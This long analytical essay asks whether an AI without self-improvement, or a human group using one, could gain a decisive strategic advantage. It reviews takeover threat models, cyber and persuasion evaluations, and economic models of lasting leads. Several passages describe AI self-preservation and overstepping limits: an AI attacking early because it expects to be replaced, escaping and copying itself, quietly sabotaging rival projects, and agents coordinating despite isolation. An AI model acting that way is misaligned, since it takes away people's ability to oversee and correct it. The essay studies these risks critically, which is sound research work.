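A project could do without self-improvement only if a fixed AI system were enough to put its owners decisively ahead. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) gives the most general argument that an AI could get that far without a sudden leap. Sotala agrees that an AI that rapidly became superhuman at everything would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he considers such a takeoff unnecessary. The AI plausibly needs some offensive capability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it, so he would first ask which skills it must master, and how well compared with people.

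### Offence against defence

On Sotala's condition, how good an AI has to be depends on the defender. The same hacking skill might be decisive against a world that never updates its software but only a nuisance to one that does. An AI could therefore become more dangerous without any change in its abilities if defences got worse. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, described how, for example, an AI would have more to attack and find it easier to survive without people as they automate more of their infrastructure.

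Sotala also used the crucial capabilities he described in a later summary to answer critics who call superintelligence a confused notion because intelligence has many dimensions. According to the abstract of his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these capabilities could appear anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

Sotala suspected that a small edge might be enough, because attack may be easier than defence. He relies on the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers take up new technology sooner than defenders, ignore laws and bureaucracy, and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. If so, an AI could win with abilities only slightly above human level, and it matters less whether a self-improving AI would soon run into diminishing returns.

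In the passage that Sotala quotes, Schneier also wrote that "for the most part, though, society still wins", because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. Needing to succeed only once is a great help only if a failed attempt is unlikely to get the attacker stopped. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker who can make 100 attempts unnoticed has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If every failure carries a 10 per cent chance that defenders find the attacker and stop it for good, its overall chance of success is about 9 per cent, even if it keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped.

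Sotala adds a condition that makes takeover harder, which is that the AI must be able to rebuild after its attack. An AI that destroyed civilisation while it still depended on power stations run by people would soon stop working. In his example, an AI with an overwhelming ability in biological warfare therefore also has moderate skill in logistics and production. He makes an exception for an AI that expects people to destroy it soon, which might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild.

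An AI needs less restraint if it can limit the damage from an attack to its opponents. Countries mostly avoid using engineered diseases as weapons because the diseases could spread back to them. An AI can't catch a disease, but it needs electricity, so an attack that wrecked the economy might hurt it more than it hurt some of its enemies.

How capable an AI must be to gain an advantage also depends on its values. A system that cared only about calculating the digits of pi could accept enormous destruction, whereas one that cared about living people would have to find gentler methods, which might take more skill. People who want to use a fixed AI for Dewey's purpose, ending the risk period while keeping the world intact, may therefore need a more capable system than an indifferent AI would have to be to take over for itself.

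### Whether power could come before self-improvement

AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argued that whether an intelligence explosion comes before a decisive advantage depends on which of two skills AI systems acquire sooner. An AI starts an intelligence explosion, if it wants to, when it is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI. It gains a decisive advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its goals. Most writers had assumed that the intelligence explosion would come first.

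He claimed only that the reverse order was plausible. Tasks differ greatly in how hard they are for AI compared with people, and in 2017 AI systems could not program other AI systems well. It would not have been surprising if that task had turned out to be exceptionally hard for them. Meanwhile, an AI with somewhat superhuman abilities in a few fields might notice a way to gain power that people would never think of. Or it might be good enough at another kind of engineering to build machines that could outcompete people, if it could obtain the materials.

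His reason for expecting AI research to come late now looks weak, because programming has become one of the things AI does best and, according to Anthropic, Claude already leads part of the company's AI research. AlexMennen also assumed that an AI good enough at AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, but that is true only if Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress holds. A stronger version of his argument is that, even if the condition does not hold, the same systems could keep getting better at attacking computers or persuading people while defences hardly changed.

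In AlexMennen's second case, the AI could build a more capable successor but holds back because it does not know how to give the successor its own preferences. An AI with an explicit description of its preferences could presumably copy it into the successor. People have no such description of their own preferences, and neither do most contemporary AI systems, so an AI without one would face the same alignment problem that its makers faced. This case fits today's trained neural networks fairly well, but it does not account for the possibility that the AI's developers may build the successor anyway. An AI that expected them to replace it would have a reason to act early, even with poor odds of success.

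An attempt at takeover without an intelligence explosion would also be more likely to fail. The AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, so its advantage would probably be less decisive. Containment would be more useful than against an AI that had already been through an intelligence explosion, where AlexMennen thought it pretty much hopeless. People might see the danger coming, because the AI's abilities would rise less suddenly. They would also have a better chance of aligning the AI, since they could watch it and step in when something went wrong. A weaker system is also less able to exploit the difference between the goals people gave it and the goals they meant.

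The AI would also have to beat other AIs. If AI advances slowly, several systems have time to overtake humanity without any of them overtaking the rest, and then none would have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Yosarian2, a commenter whose point AlexMennen added to his post, thought this was the most likely result if progress stalled near the human level, because companies would sell such systems worldwide for different purposes. Another commenter, dogiv, suspected that governments already used narrow AI in strategic planning. An AI would need to be considerably superhuman to defeat people with such tools, and reaching that level without an intelligence explosion would take a lot of time and resources. The defence in Sotala's condition therefore has to include any AI the defenders own.

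### Speed, copies and coordination

Krakovna (2015) wrote in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* that she would expect general AI to pose an existential risk even if she knew an intelligence explosion was impossible. Much of her case is that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and that programmers find it hard to specify what people value. These points explain why an AI might seek power, but they don't show whether it could succeed.

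She said that an AI has no biological limits on its memory, speed or computing power, and that one with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of other machines. She also doubted that slow progress would keep people in control. Universities and governments respond slowly to change, and an AI that took months or even years to reach human level might still outpace them.

As Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Bostrom distinguished between minds that think faster than people, groups of smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and minds that are vastly smarter in quality. A fixed system could gain the first advantage from faster computers and the second from more computers, and only the third clearly requires a better design.

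Copying could be the most important advantage of an AI that does not improve itself. A country has to train each engineer separately, but a company that has trained one skilled AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow. If one copy did the work of one professional, 10,000 copies running day and night would supply as many hours as 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks. An AI that could not align a successor with its own preferences would take less risk by copying itself, since the copies would start out with the same preferences.

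Extra copies can add only so much, because they share the same blind spots and many tasks do not divide into thousands of parallel parts. Large models also need powerful computers, which limits where an escaped copy could run. However, Krakovna notes that models are difficult to isolate when they run on clusters or in the cloud. Copies must also work together, and there is some evidence that they can. In August 2026 METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated during a security evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated.

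### How the AI would get resources

A skilled AI does not automatically have factories, money or staff. Sotala thought that the AI's makers might release it or put it in charge of a company, whereas in the familiar story it escapes and gathers resources while people hunt for it. Their reasons might be that competitors were doing the same, that they trusted the AI, that they believed it should be free, or that they were desperate, for instance because they were close to death. Criminals might also release an AI for their own purposes.

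An AI could even be in control in practice while remaining confined. If its advice had never been wrong, few employees would risk their jobs by ignoring it. In Sotala's example, Google follows an AI's strategic advice and becomes too powerful for society to stop. The AI also writes code that quietly sabotages other AI projects, and Google becomes the world's dominant power. Sotala classes this as a decisive advantage from crucial capabilities, without an intelligence explosion.

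Google begins that scenario as one of the richest companies in the world, but the scenario doesn't explain why no government would intervene in time, which is the hardest part. Christiano's objection that states would seize a rich firm's assets rather than submit to it applies fully here.

Drexler thought that AI would become useful for gaining a decisive advantage well before it could take over by itself. In a comment quoted on the wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff*, he found it extremely implausible that humanity would encounter high-level AI without first encountering AI that is "potentially decisive when employed by some group of ingenious, well-resourced human actors". If he was right, the first actor able to gain a decisive advantage with AI would probably be a human organisation.

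### Turchin's plan for an intelligence agency

In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Turchin started from the pessimistic assumption that nobody can build a safe self-improving superintelligence, and he doubted that countries would cooperate to prevent an unsafe one. He therefore looked for an AI strong enough to police the world but too limited to escape control. He proposed narrow AI that gets most of its power from large amounts of data and the resources of the organisation that owns it.

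The plan Turchin describes has four steps. First, an actor gains a decisive advantage and knows that it has one. Second, it uses the advantage to take over the world. Third, it sets up a worldwide surveillance system, which Turchin calls AI Police, to find unauthorised AI research and other sources of global risk. Fourth, it bans advanced AI research or lets the research proceed slowly along some safe path. Turchin presents this as the most logical course for a hypothetical "rational" agent and explicitly does not recommend it.

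Turchin thought this would most likely start in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, such as the US National Security Agency or its Chinese equivalent. Such a service has money, computers, secret data, sensor networks and experienced researchers. It can also read everything that universities and companies publish about AI while publishing nothing itself, which should keep it ahead of public knowledge. He put the NSA's staff at about 40,000 and its annual budget at about $10 billion.

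Turchin listed many ways in which narrow AI might help, from planning and manufacturing to cyberattacks and weapons design, and he expected a decisive advantage to require several of them together. He was most hopeful about "informational dominance", or learning an enemy's secrets while keeping one's own. His model was the machine Alan Turing designed in the Second World War to help break the German Enigma cipher. An agency with such an advantage would have better reason than most to believe it was ahead. It could also use the same tools to police AI laboratories after the takeover, whereas a system good only at planning a nuclear war would be useless for police work.

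The Enigma example shows that an informational advantage can be very large and still not be enough to win. The Allies read much of Germany's secret traffic for years but still needed enormous armies to defeat Germany. Turchin's other main example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, is weaker. He wrote that its work in the 2016 US election was in some sense already a world takeover using AI. In a comment on AlexMennen's post, ChristianKl quoted a *New York Times* report on the firm's earlier work for Ted Cruz. In one test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate.

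Turchin also suggested that a country might treat nuclear strategy as a game like Go, at which AI already beats everyone. He conceded that a perfect model of the world was unlikely without general AI. ChristianKl made a similar objection to an earlier version of the idea. He said a computer may calculate the best move once somebody has modelled a conflict, but the modelling is the hard part. His example was a proposal by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita that Israel and the Palestinians share their income from tourism, which a game-playing program would not evaluate unless a person had included it in the model.

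Research on human expertise points to a further difficulty. In a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces, chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. One reason is that forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but analysts seldom get such quick and clear feedback. Nobody has any experience of winning a nuclear war. An AI could learn from simulations instead, but what it learned would be reliable only where the simulations were accurate. Sotala replies to arguments of this kind that limits on prediction do not imply that people are close to those limits. An AI could therefore still be a better strategist than any human, but that alone would not give it the confidence a first strike would require.

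Turchin says that most of the methods he describes would give a major strategic advantage rather than a decisive one. This is a serious problem for a plan whose first step is to gain a decisive advantage. He adds that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use would be, and that the plan amounts to starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only superintelligence could ensure. An actor that overestimated its lead could cause a world war.

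Turchin also expected any advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year, but he gives no calculation for this figure. Within that time, the actor would have to take over the world and get its surveillance working well enough to stop rivals from catching up. If it succeeded, the result might be a totalitarian world government, which Bostrom has classed as an existential catastrophe. Turchin thought such a government could become corrupt or provoke catastrophic terrorism from its opponents. Its officials might use the system for private gain, and its centre might be the only place not under surveillance. An actor capable of all this would more likely be pursuing nationalistic or sectarian aims than trying to prevent dangerous AI.

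Turchin nevertheless concluded that the approach could be humanity's only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. That conclusion depends on his bleak assumptions. Someone who gives safe AI or international agreement even a modest chance of success has much less reason to accept a plan this dangerous.

Turchin's expectation about the technology has not held up well either. He wrote that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind, but the AI systems that were best at hacking in the British government's 2026 tests were general-purpose models from private companies. One such model could help with many of the fields on his list, which makes the plan easier, but a rival state may be able to buy, steal or build a similar one.

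### Cyberattack, persuasion and biology

Those tests are the best public evidence on whether a fixed system has any of the crucial capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports how an Anthropic model performed in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates it would take a human professional 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

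The same model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which test single skills. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, after getting stuck in the part that involved ordinary computers.

None of this required the model to improve itself. It had finished training before the test, and the institute gave it only a goal, access to the network and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Its results were still improving at the limit of that budget. An attacker could therefore get more out of an unchanged system by paying for more computing, which is broadly in line with Ord's equation for AI labour.

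In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The first success on the industrial simulation is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

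The institute also estimated the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For hacking tasks, that length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and the two newest models were well above the trend. These figures are rough. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test cannot measure that model's limit.

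The institute used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over a similar period. This is relevant to AlexMennen's first case, in which AI becomes good at seizing power before it becomes good at building AI. Hacking and programming draw on many of the same skills and have improved at about the same pace, so there is little reason to expect a system to be brilliant at one and poor at the other.

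Neither simulation included people defending the network or the defensive software that companies commonly use, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Sotala's condition compares offence with defence, but these tests measured offence with most defences absent.

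Even a reliable ability to take over such networks would not come close to ensuring domination. Suppose a model succeeds against any given network 60 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent. A criminal who is content with any one of ten networks will almost certainly get one. A state that wants to disable every rival's forces before they can respond is closer to an attacker who needs all ten at the first attempt, and who would succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time.

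Defenders can also use the technology. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that, when it announced the model, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming claims, but a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of what a state would do with the same model in a war.

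*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is a clear superhuman result in persuasion, one of Sotala's crucial fields. But donating is a small act that few people have any reason to prevent. To gain power over a state by persuasion, an AI would have to get officials or soldiers to do things that their colleagues, their superiors and the law opposed, and to keep them loyal afterwards. It might do better by influencing many voters slightly, although rival parties could use similar systems.

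The evidence from biology is much weaker. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed the series, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Since so few people in either group finished, the trial could have missed a real benefit, and later models may help more. The results do suggest that the novices lacked more than knowledge. A government laboratory already has trained staff, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI would add there.

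### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a general objection to inferring from results like these that an AI could take control of the world. They argue that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has clouded people's reasoning, and they propose to separate capability from power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). An AI may be able to do something in suitable conditions without being in a position to change much in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over advanced AI, and they expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling it.

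Narayanan and Kapoor base their reasons partly on the history of how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish inventing a method from building products, the early adoption of those products, and the later adaptation of people and organisations to them. A model evaluation concerns the invention stage and does not show that anyone can build a useful product on the model. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis that a long causal chain connects increases in AI capability to effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience to deal with potentially catastrophic risks. In Sotala's terms, an attacker needs more skill when society is more resilient.

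A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that benchmarks do not always measure real-world usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change. Some causes of slow adoption do not apply to the pursuit of strategic advantage. A hospital has to wait for regulators, insurers and staff, but someone attacking a computer network needs nobody's approval. A conqueror would still have to hold territory, supply its forces and get millions of people to obey, and skill at breaking into computers achieves none of these.

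The objection therefore most weakens the idea that a fixed AI could take over by itself. Such an AI starts with capability but almost no power, and it has to use that capability to gain power while people try to stop it. Sotala's advisor to a giant company has an easier task, and Turchin's intelligence agency has the easiest, since its government already commands an army, a budget and the obedience of its citizens. The agency needs its gains from AI to be large enough relative to those its rivals can get from their own AI. None of the 2026 tests measured that difference.

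## Whether a lead lasts without an intelligence explosion

The advantage an actor gets from AI over its rivals depends on how far ahead it is and whether it can stay ahead. In Bostrom's scenario, the leader finishes its takeoff before the runner-up can respond. Slower progress gives rivals time to buy, copy or steal what the leader has, so without an intelligence explosion the leader may have to hold its lead for years.

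### Kokotajlo's argument from a slow takeoff

Christiano expected AI to change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Others often cite him to argue that many projects would share in the growth and none could dominate the rest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast for the sake of argument but denied that it ruled out a dominant actor. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

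Kokotajlo noted that military technology has advanced quickly since industrialisation. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If technology advanced ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead before, and if it advanced a hundred times faster, a lead of just under four months would be. A lead of a few months to three years might therefore be enough, and Kokotajlo considered leads of that length fairly common.

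The 30-year figure is based on great powers, which already had armies, shipyards and taxpayers. A company with the same technological lead would start without these, so it would presumably need a longer lead or control of a state.

People sometimes told Kokotajlo that no project could pull so far ahead unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a simple model in which the leader doesn't need to, because each project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are 900 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and its nearest rival has 50. The leader can then use 1,000 ideas and the rival 950. If a project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, the leader makes new discoveries about 5 per cent faster and its advantage in ideas grows.

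The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought secrets were much harder to keep across a whole economy than in one laboratory.

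He also did not expect a secretive project to run out of money quickly. When he wrote, DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. That example is less reassuring in an economy growing ten times faster, where investors who wait three years for a return could fall far behind those who reinvest their profits. A project could sell access to its AI without publishing how it works, but customers might still learn something from its answers.

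In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, with one of them a year ahead. Leaks and spying cut its lead to six months, which he says is by then worth 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. For that to be true, progress would have to be 30 to 300 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, which is well beyond the forecast he started from. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years.

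### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused two measures of a lead, how many more ideas the leader has than its rival and how long the rival needs to catch up. He explains the error in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). When everyone discovers ideas faster, a rival needs less time to catch up with a leader that has the same number of secret ideas.

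For example, suppose the two projects each gain about ten ideas a month and the leader is 40 ideas ahead, which gives it a four-month lead. If outsiders then publish so much more that each project gains about 100 ideas a month, being 40 ideas ahead amounts to a lead of only 12 days. The leader would need to be 400 ideas ahead to remain four months ahead.

Kokotajlo compares projects that rely on their own discoveries to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks greatly.

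A project can preserve more of its lead if it makes more of the progress itself. With the same 40-idea lead and a pace of 100 ideas a month, if the leader finds 10 of every 100 ideas itself and the rival has only the other 90, the gap after a year is 160 ideas, or just under two months of the rival's progress. If the leader finds 30 of every 100, the gap is 400 ideas, or nearly six months.

This fits Kokotajlo's revised view. He concluded that his core argument had failed, and that distributing takeoff more widely automatically tends to make a decisive advantage much less likely. But he still thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He also kept his claims that faster progress shortens the lead an actor needs and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are plausible.

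He reports that Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller entity such as a company could do so. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AIs had taken over the corporation. This is a reason to think a company might acquire a state's advantage, but it does not show that the advantage would be decisive.

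In Bostrom's argument, an intelligence explosion can preserve a project's lead in time because the project's own AI drives most of its progress, so rivals do not share in the acceleration. But an AI need not improve itself for its owner to make progress in private. A government that ran a million copies of a fixed system on secret weapons research would also accelerate alone, for as long as its rivals lacked a comparable system.

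### What a four-month lead would be worth

Suppose that a leader is four months ahead and that technology advances at ten times its normal pace. If the lead stays at four months, it is worth 40 months of ordinary progress. If imitation and leaks also become ten times faster, rivals catch up in about 12 days, and the lead is worth four months again. In general,

value of the lead in ordinary progress = original lead × speed-up of technology ÷ speed-up of imitation.

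If imitation became three times faster while technology became ten times faster, the four-month lead would be worth about 13 months.

Even 40 months is far below Kokotajlo's standard of 30 years. To turn four months into 30 years, technology would have to speed up 90 times as much as imitation. This is just within the most favourable end of his range, where technology advances a hundred times faster and rivals take as long as before to catch up.

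Imitation may speed up less than research, because spies have to win people's trust and a rival that steals a design still has to train staff and build equipment. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that the social side of leaking and spying might lag behind technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was not sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

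Rivals could also use AI to break into the leader's computers, reconstruct its methods from its products, or find the same ideas independently. Just knowing that something works helps them decide which experiments are worth running.

### Whether progress could become ten times faster

These calculations assume a large speed-up. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and that this does not depend on AI software improving itself ever faster. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

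The argument rests on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, grows much faster because companies keep building more computers and making AI systems more efficient. Once AI supplies about as much research effort as people do, it accounts for most of the growth in the total.

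MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Ord, allow for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In their model, making a century of progress in a decade takes about a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because physical experiments and equipment would hold research back.

In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity with human researchers after power constraints have stopped any further growth in training runs. There is no self-sustaining software loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run AI doubles each year. Over a decade, this multiplies AI research effort by about ten million, a thousand times what the stricter requirement demands. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the increase at ten billion even if computing power stops growing,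 but the smaller figure is enough for their conclusion.)

The argument makes several substantial assumptions. AI must be able to do almost all the intellectual work of research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades. Its owners must devote a significant share of it to research, and governments must not agree to slow down. Extra thinking must also make up for scarce laboratories, through better-designed experiments, simulations and the reuse of old data. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons for this last assumption, but the tenfold allowance for physical delays is a judgement rather than a measurement.

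AI still helps improve AI in the conservative scenario. Algorithms keep getting better, and systems that can do almost all research would presumably do much of the work of improving them. In the first section's terms, AI assists AI research without setting off a self-sustaining loop.

A stricter test is to freeze the software and let only the number of copies grow. If computing power doubles every year, AI's research effort grows about 1,000-fold in ten years. If AI and human research effort start out equal, total effort rises about 500-fold. That is close to the 600-fold increase that their simple model requires for a century of progress in a decade, but far below the 10,000-fold increase required when they allow for physical delays. With those delays, a fixed AI could still speed up technology considerably, but it would not reach that pace.

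Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of overall progress does not require every field to advance, since rapid gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow ones in medicine or particle physics. That is reasonable for overall progress, but someone seeking military power needs progress in particular fields. A century's worth of mathematics in ten years does not by itself produce a working missile defence, and a four-month lead in a field that has barely accelerated still amounts to about four months of progress at the usual pace.

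### Sytsma's model of economic dominance

The leader might also use an early lead in ideas to become richer, and then use the money to widen the lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when this would happen. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains lead to further gains and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

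Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- x, the gap in the quality of their AI technology
- z, the gap in how widely they use AI in their economies
- h, the gap in the hardware available to run it
- y, the gap in income.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The leader begins with advantages that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. After that, with his symbols slightly simplified, the gaps change as follows:

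ẋ = λ₁x + βz

ż = ρx + λ₂z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

ḣ = μy + λ₃h

A dot marks a rate of change per year. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for instance because knowledge spreads. The leader learns from using AI at a rate β, and better technology leads it to use AI more widely at a rate ρ. It puts part of its extra income into hardware at a rate μ. When there is too little hardware to run the AI, the term with τ holds back its use, and h replaces z in the first equation because the leader can learn only from systems it can run.

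The income gap depends on technology, AI use, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, y equals x + z when hardware is plentiful. Slower investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows without limit if λ₁ + λ₂ is positive or if

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing renewed it. Their product is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though knowledge spreads just as easily as before, because the leader learns from wider use faster than the follower catches up.

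When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the lead grows if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

Sytsma considers values of μ from 0.003 to 0.1. He matches the low end to current spending on AI infrastructure, about 0.3 per cent of output, and the high end represents a wartime effort of about 10 per cent. If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2, β must exceed 0.2 at the wartime level and 13 at the current level, but the highest value of β he considers is 1. On these numbers, scarce hardware protects the follower until the leader starts to invest on a wartime scale, after which it can protect the leader.

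Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. After 20 simulated years, about half of them (2,024) had an income gap of at least a hundred to one. At a hundred to one, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would invest ten times the follower's entire output every year. λ₁ was negative in only 82 of these cases, meaning that the technology gap did not feed on itself. Sytsma classes the others as cases with an intelligence explosion.

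That 4 per cent share understates how often an advantage arose without an explosion, because λ₁ is positive in about 62.5 per cent of draws from Sytsma's range of −0.30 to 0.50. When λ₁ is positive, the lead cannot fade in the model. The next table compares draws with positive and negative λ₁, with group sizes estimated from that range.

| Technology gap | Simulations | Lead fades | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
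|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds on itself (λ₁ positive) | about 2,500 | 0 | 1,942 (about 78%) |
| Tends to close (λ₁ negative) | about 1,500 | 844 (about 56%) | 82 (about 5%) |

In the remaining simulations, the lead grew too slowly to reach a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income was on average only 30 per cent higher than the follower's, so a lead that grows without limit in theory can still be modest for decades.

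Of the 82 cases, 80 depended on the leader turning extra income into more hardware, and two came from the loop between learning and wider use alone. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the lead faded. With fast investment, 46 per cent of simulations reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62 per cent after a 24-month one.

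The percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for β and ρ. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and he let both vary from 0 to 1. When both are at their midpoints, βρ is 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ is typically around 0.03 when the technology gap tends to close. Learning from use would therefore usually be strong enough to widen the lead if hardware never ran short. Narrower ranges for β and ρ would make lasting leads without an explosion even rarer.

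λ₁ describes the gap between the blocs, not the pace of technology, so the table does not quite separate AI that improves itself from AI that does not. λ₁ could be negative even if both blocs had self-improving AI, as long as they copied each other's methods quickly. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace all human labour, including that of AI researchers. His results support the claim that a lead can grow without an accelerating technology gap, which is narrower than the claim that it can grow with AI that does not improve.

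Without an intelligence explosion, followers have more time to respond to a lead and can achieve more. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research, starting once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, the measures prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in about two-thirds of the cases without an explosion, compared with 6 per cent of the cases with one. They worked better when they started earlier.

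### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Sytsma's model the leader has one rival, but world domination requires power over everyone. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) examines whether the country leading in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of global output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can.) It considers how trade, the spread of technology and the resources of outer space would affect the result.

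Forethought labels the analysis it published speculative and tentative. The leader would grow so much larger than all other countries combined that it could dominate them if it chose. The main attraction of this path is that the leader would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm.

Davidson's mechanism is superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger. Under exponential growth, a fixed head start in time keeps the leader at a constant multiple of its rival's size, but under superexponential growth that multiple keeps increasing, as it does in Ord's equations for AI capability.

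Growth can be superexponential without AI redesigning itself. If AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, and a larger workforce can improve technology of every kind. But if technology stands still, factories that build factories produce only exponential growth, and the leader pulls further ahead only by reinvesting more than its rivals or using its investment better. If the AI is fixed, faster-than-exponential growth has to come from improvements in other technology, such as cheaper robots and power stations.

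Outgrowing the rest of the world would also take a long time without an extreme difference in growth rates. A country with a quarter of world output would have to grow about 300-fold relative to everyone else combined to reach 99 per cent. Sytsma's hundredfold gap after 20 years implies that the leader's income grows about 26 per cent a year faster than the follower's. At that rate, the country would need almost 25 years, during which rivals could copy its technology, trade with it or form a bloc against it.

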